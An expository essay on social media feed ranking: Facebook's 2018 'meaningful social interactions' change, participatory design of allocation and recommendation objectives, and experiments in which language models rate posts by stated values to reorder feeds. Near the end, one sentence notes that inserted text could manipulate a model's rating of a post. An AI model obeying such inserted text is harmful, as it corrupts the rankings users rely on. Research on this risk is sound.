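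Political parties said they had adapted to the new ranking. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The parties were describing their own behaviour, and some may have blamed Facebook for campaigns they would have run anyway. Still, the shift they described is what one would expect if people who depend on a ranking learn what it rewards, as publishers once did with clickbait.

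Outside researchers have used their own data to look for the change. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and analysed a sample of posts from those sources from 2012 to 2023. They found that the political share of posts rose sharply with the 2018 update because the number of non-political posts fell, while the number of political posts did not grow. Their data cover what these sources published, but not what Facebook's ranking showed people. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, studied links to popular American news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found two periods in which the gap between liberals' and conservatives' news widened and news quality fell, and linked these periods to two major feed updates based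 on their timing. Engagement rose in the first period and fell in the second, so the two shifts probably did not work in the same way.

*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found across six countries that negative political posts by news organisations received about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than other political news posts. This is consistent with what the parties reported, because people respond very differently to a gloomy report on unemployment and an attack on an opponent, even though both are negative.

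### How Facebook changed the score

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, focused on reshares, where its researchers had found misinformation and toxicity to be unusually common. One term in the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", moved a post higher in the feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that giving this term less weight for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

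Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It had also begun using survey answers in its ranking, as it explained in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019).

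Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's ranking counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from that September. In 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the weight in July 2019, but the company abandoned a worldwide change at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions as worth less than others. One employee pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes may need posts that make people angry.

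The meaning of a reaction was also unclear. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to signal dislike, but doing so led the system to show them more similar posts. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

Once the angry reaction's weight was zero, the data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large these reductions were. The angry reaction was a small part of the total score. In 2020 users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have contributed only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. Their weight mattered because they clustered on particular posts. In the invented example, a zero weight lowers the accusation's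 score from 303 to 258, which is still higher than the guide's, because most of the accusation's points come from comments.

Facebook also corrected how it counted comments. It stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes, and planned to exclude deleted ones. These rules filter out crude attempts to game the score, but they would not exclude the comments in a long quarrel.

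Demoting bad posts afterwards did not reliably work either. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as high as a billion, and those stayed at the top of the feed even after the company halved their scores.

### Meta's reply and other explanations

Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, replied in October 2021 that the change prioritised conversations between family and friends, and that research shows these are better for well-being. She added, in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. Neil Potts, the company's vice president for trust and safety, told NPR that he would "categorically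 deny" that polarisation leads to engagement and so to money.

Pietsch's history is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames Facebook for the country's divisions, but it does not address the narrower finding of the company's own researchers that the score gave publishers and parties a reason to post divisive material. More relevantly, a spokeswoman told Metz that the change was no "sea change" because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. Emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017, so some of what critics attribute to the 2018 change may have started earlier.

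Events outside Facebook also make the effects of the feed change hard to isolate. A risk-protection firm counted 43% more insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but a constitutional crisis could have produced that increase however Facebook ranked posts. In the United States, Donald Trump's digital strategist, Brad Parscale, believed Facebook wanted to reduce the spread of conservative videos. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found a shift in Republican groups' favour towards the end of 2018. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

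### Were users better off?

Stray and colleagues called MSI "an explicit proxy for well-being" in their 2021 agenda paper and noted that no information on outcomes had been published. Some has since leaked. Cunningham and colleagues reported no difference in general well-being after six months among 100,000 people. That result may come from "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", an internal document that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

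The survey was probably large enough to find a modest effect. If the company had divided the 100,000 equally between the two groups, it could have detected a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. But the comparison could have missed a benefit that comes from receiving comments. Users who kept the old ranking still had friends on the new one, and those friends may have commented on their posts more often, so both groups could have had some of the benefit. The result does not support the claim that the change improved well-being, but it cannot rule out a benefit that spread to everyone.

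### A poor measure or a commercial goal?

On one reading, Facebook had a sincere aim and measured it badly. The research it cited was about personal exchanges with close friends, but the score counted any five-word comment from anyone, though it gave less weight to strangers. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, observed that the survey behind the weights apparently did not ask people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook had replaced one set of behavioural counts with another and called the new total "meaningful social interactions", the value it was supposed to measure.

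The rival reading is that Facebook's goal was commercial from the start. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The experiments behind the weights were designed to predict how much more people would post. When the new ranking began to reduce daily use on Android phones in India in April 2018, the company found it could make up the loss with recommended videos, the kind of passive viewing it had called bad for well-being. By the end of September it had picked 11 countries for a mix of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team judged MSI by its effect on use rather than well-being, concluding that it "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

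The evidence suggests that Facebook did not simply choose the feed that earned the most. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal test from February 2018 in which researchers all but removed ranking for 0.05% of users, and the company made more money from them. Zuckerberg had also said publicly that he expected time on the platform to fall. Neither fact shows that well-being came first, because a company worried about losing its users over several years might also accept less revenue and less time on the platform. In a training video, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" to users and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

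At launch, both motives favoured more comments between friends, so the launch cannot be used to tell them apart. Later decisions are more informative. Zuckerberg would not extend the limit on predicted reshares if it reduced MSI too much, even though his staff had evidence that the existing limit reduced false content. By then the company was protecting the score from a correction meant to help users, and commercial interest explains that better than a measurement error does. But commercial interest does not explain why the score favoured quarrels. A public broadcaster with no advertising would also have ranked the accusation above the bus guide if it had given 30 points to every comment of five words.

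## How have affected communities and creators helped to set the objectives?

Facebook's own staff chose the value behind the 2018 feed change, wrote the survey and set the points. The 2021 research agenda proposed giving affected people a say in such choices, and its main example was 412 Food Rescue, a food-donation service in Pittsburgh. The service takes surplus food from shops and canteens, chooses a food pantry, shelter or other non-profit to receive it, and asks volunteers to drive it there. Employees called dispatchers chose the recipients, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose whichever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

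*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with the service on an algorithm that ranks possible recipients for each donation. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods would get less. The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session.

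### From judgements to models

The researchers used eight factors, drawn mostly from earlier interviews with the same groups. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. In the first session, each participant looked at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and said which of the two should get the food. A program then searched for the weights that best explained these choices, using this formula:

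value of recipient x to participant i = Σₖ βᵢₖ × xₖ

Here xₖ is the recipient's figure for factor k, and βᵢₖ is the weight that participant i seems to give it. The formula has the same form as a ranking score, but the weights come from a participant instead of the company. The model assumes that people's judgements vary randomly around the formula's result, so it can tolerate a few inconsistent answers.

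In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to each factor. They then compared the two models without being told which was which, and saw how well each predicted their answers to 50 new pairs. Ten of the 15 chose the model learned from their answers, and five chose their own rules.

The two methods could produce quite different policies from the same person. One staff member's rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short journeys, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model learned from her choices because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules, although they predicted only 76% of his new answers, against 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. People's choices often differ from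 the values they state, and here each participant decided which should count.

### How the models vote

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points by position. With m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. The recipient with the most total points comes first.

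Participants also helped decide how many votes each group should have, and all but one thought some groups should have more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers then divided each group's share equally among its members.

Suppose that three recipients could take a load of bread and that the members of each group agree with one another.

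| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | After-school club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
| Donors | 11 | After-school club | Shelter | Pantry |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points. The shelter gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143, and the club gets 24 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 46. The shelter wins because no group ranks it last. If only first choices had counted, the pantry would have won by 46 votes to 43.

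A dispatcher makes the final choice after seeing the top twelve recipients, with their scores and each group's average ranking. Nearly all the participants liked this arrangement, since a dispatcher may know things that the eight factors leave out.

### Was the distribution fairer?

*WeBuildAI* reports a test on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The researchers compared the recipients their algorithm ranked first with those the dispatchers had chosen.

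| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

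In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without making journeys longer. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but they could not tell whether a recipient would have refused a donation or whether a volunteer would have agreed to the drive.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from participation. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, though it did not favour poorer areas. The dispatchers' choices were uneven partly because they remembered the organisations they had used recently, so any consistent formula might have done better. A comparison with an algorithm designed by the staff alone would have helped to settle this.

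The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews, in which every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. However, the interviewers were part of the team that built the system, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a kind of trust that a company with millions of users could hardly reproduce. One volunteer still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less, because its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food.

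The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected that she had been hearing only from the people who complained.

### What musicians mean by fair exposure

Musicians on a music service are in roughly the position of the food pantries, with listeners' attention as the scarce good. For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians in Spanish between December 2019 and March 2020. Their styles ranged from jazz to hip-hop. Five considered themselves internationally known, and most had started their careers in Uruguay or Spain.

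All nine musicians interviewed by Ferraro and colleagues wanted services to recommend less popular music as well as hits, and to promote women's music until listening was balanced. Ferraro and colleagues report that the musicians raised the under-representation of women in answer to an open question that did not mention gender. However, the published interview guide mentions gender as an example in a question about popularity, so the agreement may not have been entirely spontaneous.

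The musicians disagreed on other questions. Three thought an artist with more songs should get more recommendations, four thought not, and two were undecided. Three wanted quotas for local music, while most of the others wanted services to promote it but doubted that quotas were the right method. One proposed measuring "local" by distance from the listener, because music near the border between Uruguay and Brazil has more in common with Brazilian music than national quotas would allow for. Another wanted the quotas reversed, so that listeners in large countries would have to hear music from small ones.

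They also cared about things that play counts don't measure. One musician objected that a service's automatic "radio" mixed his band's songs with those of a band whose ideology he rejected. Two complained that their profiles put old hits above recent work.

Spotify's definition of a fair playlist requires artists at different levels of popularity. This fits the musicians' wish for less dominance by stars, and a computer can check it easily. But a playlist of ten American men, some famous and some obscure, could satisfy the definition without meeting the musicians' wishes on gender or local music. Ferraro and colleagues also criticise Mehrotra and colleagues' paper, which is behind this kind of measure, for giving no reason for its choice of definition. The musicians would not have supplied a complete alternative, though, because they had no agreed position on quotas or on the size of an artist's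 catalogue.

Two of the wishes the musicians agreed on are in some tension. They did not want services to influence listeners' taste in styles, but they wanted services to change how often people hear women and lesser-known artists. A service can satisfy both only if it can change which artists people hear without changing which styles they hear, and that may be difficult where a style has few women or few stars.

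In the interviews reported in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), very few users had thought about fairness to the people who supply the items. After a short discussion, many said such fairness mattered to them, but most were still unsure how it would affect their own recommendations.

### Metrics designed by the people recommended

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked people to design measures of fairness. They ran four online focus groups with six content creators and seven users of dating apps, whose profiles are also recommended by a system, and gave them no definition of fairness. Participants described unfair experiences, turned them into goals, and proposed a metric, the data it would need and the threshold at which a platform would count as fair.

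Creators and dating-app users had nearly opposite complaints. Creators felt that platforms showed their work to too few people or suppressed it without explanation. Dating-app users worried more about being shown to the wrong people. One woman who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men, and another user received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. The wider exposure that would help creators could make these problems worse.

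One creator proposed that average exposure for different demographic groups should be within 5% of each other. Two others wanted to measure how small accounts fare against large ones. A platform can do well on the first metric and badly on the second. For example, if two demographic groups have ten creators each, every creator in the first group might get 1,000 views, while one creator in the second gets 9,100 and the other nine get 100 each. The platform would pass the first test because both groups average 1,000 views, despite the large gap within the second group. The first metric would also require the platform to collect data on race or gender, which some creators might refuse to give.

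Participants found weaknesses in the metrics they had designed before anyone deployed them. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once a number looked good. Another pointed out that a platform could meet a target for a minority by making the app so unpleasant for its members that hardly any stayed. Both concerns are examples of Goodhart's law.

In one group, an illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she regarded as theft. Another participant made such art and said a ban would be unfair to him. Smith and colleagues conclude that the platform could not satisfy both. The two disagreed about who had a legitimate claim to an audience, which better measurement would not have resolved.

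The musicians' study and this one produced ideas for objectives, which platform operators remain free to ignore. Neither study describes a platform that had agreed to act on the results.

### Juries and assemblies

Lee and colleagues drew on social choice theory, which studies ways of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) distinguishes this from participatory democracy, which involves citizens in a wide range of civic decisions. The distinction matters for the illustrator and her opponent because a vote would record their opposing preferences, while a discussion might lead to something neither had proposed, such as labelling generated images and letting viewers filter them out.

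Under Stray's 2020 proposal, a company and the affected community would choose a measure of well-being together. The community would influence how the company judges its products, but not individual ranking weights. The proposal was a recommendation, and neither it nor the Partnership on AI workshop that contributed to the 2022 list of values bound any company.

Digital juries, which Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed in 2020, deal with single cases. A small panel of users considers a disputed post and decides what the platform should do about it, either by voting separately or after a discussion. People who served on juries in an experiment considered the process fairer than platforms' usual moderation, but they disagreed about whether a platform should have to obey the verdict, and no platform did so in the experiment. Juries could influence a recommender if their verdicts were used to train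 a classifier, though somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the classifier.

In 2021, Aviv Ovadya proposed platform assemblies for deciding broader policy. Each assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the affected population. Its members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make recommendations, as citizens' assemblies do for governments. A company could promise in advance to adopt the recommendations, but the assembly has only the power that the company gives it.

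Meta has tried something similar on a large scale. In its 2022 community forum, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In a second forum in 2023, about 1,500 people from four countries discussed AI chatbots. Meta chose the subjects and kept the final decision. Neither forum covered the weights used to rank posts in the Facebook or Instagram feed.

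### Who takes part, and what can they refuse?

Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Their example is school assignment, where families rank schools and an algorithm allocates the places. A ranking is a coarse and incomplete record of what a family needs. A family that considers every available school unsafe can still only put them in order. The algorithm might respect everyone's rankings as well as possible and still leave the inequality between schools unchanged.

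WeBuildAI has a milder version of this problem. Participants could decide how much poverty should count, but the researchers had chosen the factors, keeping those that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out the type of organisation and its address so that participants would not rely on assumptions about clients' race, age or gender. That was reasonable, but it was also a value judgement that participants did not vote on. The factors did come from interviews with stakeholders, though, and the researchers planned to let people comment on them online. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources. Where power and resources are unequal, they want tools that support informed deliberation and help people challenge the algorithm's logic.

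The choice of participants is open to criticism in all these studies. In Pittsburgh, all but one were white, and none were people who would eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know little about how donations reach them, and that the service had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Seven of the nine musicians were men, and most of the creators and dating-app users were white women. Choosing people by lottery, with quotas, would be better than calling for volunteers, but those with two jobs or small children would probably decline more often. Even after correcting for age and income, people who accept may differ from people who refuse in ways nobody has recorded, a problem that satisfaction surveys share.

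Participants might also vote strategically. In the bread example, suppose the staff prefer the pantry and know the shelter is its main rival. If they rank the shelter last instead of second, its score falls from 143 to 97, the club's rises to 92, and the pantry wins with 111. Lee and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to be a problem in their system, because participants train a model to vote on many future donations that they cannot predict, rather than voting on each donation themselves.

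This is a good reply to manipulation of single decisions, but it is less convincing if someone exaggerates a factor that helps them every time. For example, the manager of a large food pantry could train a model that always favours large organisations. Eight recipient organisations share 24 votes in every 100, so one manager has only three and would gain little unless others did the same. Musicians who depend on a platform for their income would have a stronger reason to coordinate. Lee and colleagues say the question needs testing in real use.

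Finally, an operator may consult people only for show. Robertson and Salehi warn that too much emphasis on individual preferences can create "only a facade of democracy". *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations lead to nothing tangible. Lee and colleagues don't think every consultation has to be binding. An organisation can use people's models to inform its designers while keeping full control of the algorithm, and this may still correct its assumptions, as it did with the volunteers. This argument is strongest when the organisation says beforehand how much control people will have. People can also organise without the operator's agreement. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace evaluate employers and support one another.

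### From a food service to a large platform

No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show affected people setting an objective for a large recommender and the operator then changing the deployed system to match. *The Right to AI* still relies on WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that models contributed by different people could vote by the Borda count. However, its researchers assembled and ran all the systems they tested, and they did not implement collective governance.

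Part of the obstacle is technical. The Pittsburgh algorithm took about five seconds to rank recipients for a donation, and its participants had to understand only eight factors. A social feed has to respond in a fraction of a second and may use hundreds of factors, many of them predictions with no everyday meaning. A platform could avoid running thousands of participants' models each time somebody opened the app by using them to audit its rankings afterwards, a use that Lee and colleagues suggest. It would still need to decide what to do when the audit found that its rankings conflicted with those models.

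## How do language models rank posts by stated values?

Before people can weigh the factors in a social feed, as participants did in Pittsburgh, they need factors they can understand. Researchers have tried to supply these with language models. The model rates each post for a value defined in ordinary words, and the feed orders posts by these ratings.

This is a quicker form of values engineering. A company that trains a classifier first has to collect labelled examples, while a language model can often apply a concept from its definition alone. The usual procedure has five steps:

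1. Define the value, preferably by adapting a measure that social scientists have already tested.
2. Write a prompt that contains the definition and a rating scale, and run it on each post.
3. Compare the model's ratings with people's ratings on a sample of posts.
4. Multiply each rating by a weight for that value and add up the results.
5. Sort the feed by the total.

The fourth step uses the same kind of formula as an ordinary ranking score:

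score of a post = Σᵥ wᵥ × rᵥ

Here rᵥ is the model's rating of the post for value v, and wᵥ is the weight a user or platform gives that value. If the weight is negative, posts that express the value move down the feed.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 6 and weights from −1 to 1. Two users, Ana and Ben, could each see the bus guide, the accusation against the mayor, and a friend's report of winning a charity race. Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, because she is tired of boasting. Ben gives caring 0.25 and achievement 1. The accusation gets a rating of 1 for caring because its author mentions pensioners.

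| Post | Caring | Achievement | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus guide | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Race report | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Accusation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ben sees the race report first and the accusation last. Ana sees the bus guide first and the accusation second, because the race report loses as many points for achievement as it gains for caring. She probably did not intend that ranking. If the model had rated the accusation 0 for caring, it would have tied with the race report, so a one-point error can affect the order.

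### From a political survey to a prompt

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, proposed taking a feed's objective from an established social-science measure. They called the result a societal objective function. They chose a measure of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had used in a study of 32,059 people. It has eight parts:

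- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

The original survey measures people's attitudes, such as whether they think their party should refuse to accept elections it loses. To apply it to posts, Jia and colleagues asked how much a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two of the researchers wrote detailed rating rules and scored 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight attitudes. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither scored 1, a post with one scored 2, and a post with both scored 3. The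 ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

The researchers then turned the same rules into eight prompts for the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In each prompt, they named and defined one attitude, listed the features to look for, and asked for a rating with a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals ranked the posts similarly to the researchers' own totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

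The separate ratings were less reliable. GPT-4 matched the human rating in 81.5% of cases on average, but 79.2% of the human ratings were 1, so a program that always answered 1 would have done almost as well. On support for undemocratic practices, agreement was slightly worse than chance. The researchers had rated 99% of the test posts 1, while GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of them higher.

The prompt may partly explain these errors. Under its rules, a post gets a 2 if it contains name-calling or emotional language but shows no support for undemocratic practices. It gets a 3 only if it shows such support and contains both name-calling and emotional language. No rule covers a calm, polite post arguing that a party should ignore an election result. The rating therefore depends heavily on tone, although the definition concerns what people are willing to do to democracy. The errors barely affected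 the total because very few posts in the sample promoted undemocratic practices.

### Did the feeds change how people felt?

Before automating the ratings, Jia and colleagues tested whether feeds based on the human ratings had an effect. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 Americans who supported either major party to seven groups. Six groups scrolled through 60 political posts on a mock social network, each with a different ranking or design, and the seventh saw no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, and the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

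| What participants saw | Animosity compared with the engagement-ranked feed (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 |
| Anti-democratic posts moved down | −4.97 |
| Chronological order | −4.82 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.48 |
| Anti-democratic posts hidden behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 (not significant) |

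None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. People spent about as long on the feed that moved posts down as on the engagement-ranked one. Only the warnings made people more likely to say that the platform threatened free expression.

After the agreement test on 200 posts, which was the second study, the researchers ran a third in June 2023. They recruited 558 new participants and compared three feeds. Average animosity was 74.8 with the feed ranked by engagement, 69.0 with the feed that moved posts down based on human ratings, and 69.3 with the feed that did so based on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4's ratings, though imperfect, had about the same effect as the researchers' own.

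The third study is stronger evidence than the first. The first study's p-values for moving and replacing posts (0.02 and 0.04) match a calculation that doesn't correct for the 21 comparisons between groups, though the paper describes a correction. The third study was a preregistered replication with only three groups, and its results appear to remain significant after correction.

However, it had no chronological feed. In the first study, chronological order, which requires no ratings, reduced animosity almost as much as moving posts down did. The experiments may therefore show mainly that sorting political posts by engagement makes people more hostile. People who saw no feed were the least hostile.

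The mock feeds were also entirely political, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts. Participants in the first study scrolled for about seven minutes and answered questions immediately afterwards. A later ten-day experiment on X tested the approach on people's own feeds.

### Letting users choose the values

In those experiments, the researchers chose the value and applied it to everyone, but two later systems let users choose. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by any of 78 values. The team started with 145 values from six sources, including the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a study of Reddit communities, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

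The researchers dropped values that a single post cannot express, such as control over the recommender or diversity of content, which left 111. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts. Merging keeps the library manageable but can combine values that differ in meaning. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has selected.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built their system on Schwartz's 19 values. GPT-4o rates each post on all 19 at once, from 0 to 6, using the post's text, images and links. The prompt contains definitions of the values and two posts that the researchers had rated. Users set the weight of each value with a slider, and some sliders have plainer names than Schwartz's, such as "lawfulness" instead of "rule conformity".

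People seem to like having many values to choose from. Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, and ten preferred the full library to one of the six lists. In their experiment with 257 people, 44 received the full library and the others received a single list. Those with the library selected, on average, almost half of its 78 values in a short session, and 32% of them selected even the least popular value, "committing". Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence that people need a large library. It could also reflect curiosity, since participants were being paid to try a new tool.

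### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

A slider is of little use if moving it has no visible effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether participants could see a difference between two unlabeled versions of their X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by values. Each version showed the top 20 posts from a pool of roughly 200 to 270.

In the first experiment, 141 people judged which of two feeds contained more posts expressing a particular value, always one they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they did not recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials. The success rate was 89.7% for caring and 62.0% for "self-directed actions". It was lowest for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people), at 47.1%, which is no better than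 guessing.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to identify the feed that followed their settings. Those who moved one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The lower rate would result if people recognised the feed in only 23% of trials and guessed in the rest. Moving more than two sliders did not lower the success rate much further.

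Among people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the new feed's order was almost unrelated to X's, so the reordering was large enough to notice. It is more likely that users had trouble predicting what a mixture of weights would look like, or disagreed with GPT-4o about which posts expressed the values. This is a problem for a library of 78 values, where a user can easily set 30 weights. The settings may feel precise, but the user has little chance of checking that the feed follows them.

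As a supplementary test, Kolluri and colleagues asked three other language models, rather than people, to pick out the feeds that Alexandria had produced. Each model received a user's weights and the contents of two feeds, and had to answer A or B. The models chose the value-ranked feed 71.3% of the time on average. A Gemini 2.5 model was right in 77.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 76.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 61.0%.

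This result shows that users' weights leave a detectable pattern in the feed, so the program works roughly as its designers intended. But it does not show that people would notice the pattern, because the judges could see the exact weights and compare them with every post, which few users would do.

The judge models may also share the scoring model's mistakes. If GPT-4o-mini treats any solemn remark as "wisdom", a judge that makes the same mistake will correctly identify a feed full of solemn remarks as the "wisdom" feed. The Gemini model's success suggests the result does not depend on using another OpenAI model as the judge, though models from different companies can still misread posts in similar ways. The test also does not measure whether users were happier with the feed.

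### How accurate are the ratings?

The two systems' designers also compared the models' ratings with people's, as did Epstein and colleagues, who collected the human ratings that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used. The table shows error as the average distance from the consensus of several raters. For an individual rater, the consensus excludes that person's own rating.

| Study | Scoring model | Scale | Model's error | An individual's error |
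|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0–2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0–6 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o with further training | 0–6 | 0.76 | 1.11 |

In each case the model came closer to the consensus than a typical person did. But when Epstein and colleagues compared rankings of the values in a post, GPT-4o without further training agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with one another.

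The results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose three people rate a post 6 for humility and three rate it 0. Each person is 3.6 points from the average of the other five. A model that answers 3 has no error when compared with the overall average, though nobody gave the post a 3. A model with low error therefore predicts the average rating well, but an individual user may still disagree with many of its ratings.

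Kolluri and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini was right 81.2% of the time about whether a post expressed a value, but they checked only 12 of the 78 values. They chose roughly equal numbers of posts that the model had rated 0, 1 and 2. In a real feed, most posts would probably score 0 for a rare value, so the model could miss a larger share of the posts that express it than in this sample.

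All these ratings depend on the prompt and the model. Jia and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to GPT-4's answers, so the same post could receive different ratings on different runs. They also warn that a model may misunderstand how a particular community writes, and that someone could insert text into a post to manipulate its rating. The four papers share a co-author, Michael Bernstein of Stanford University, so they are not fully independent checks on one another.

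A newer model would not necessarily solve the accuracy problem. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 performed about as well as GPT-4 on their task. Epstein and colleagues obtained a large improvement without switching models, by training GPT-4o on the average human ratings of 600 posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o in their 2026 paper, so their results can't show how much later models would improve the ratings. A better model might follow a definition more consistently, but when two people read the same post differently, no single rating can satisfy both.

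### Expressing a value and serving it

Even an accurate rating describes only what a post expresses. Alexandria's library of values includes "accuracy (factuality)", and many users gave it a positive weight. But GPT-4o-mini judges a post from its text, images and link descriptions, which are rarely enough to tell whether a claim, such as an accusation against a local mayor, is true, so a user who asks for accuracy may get posts that only sound factual.

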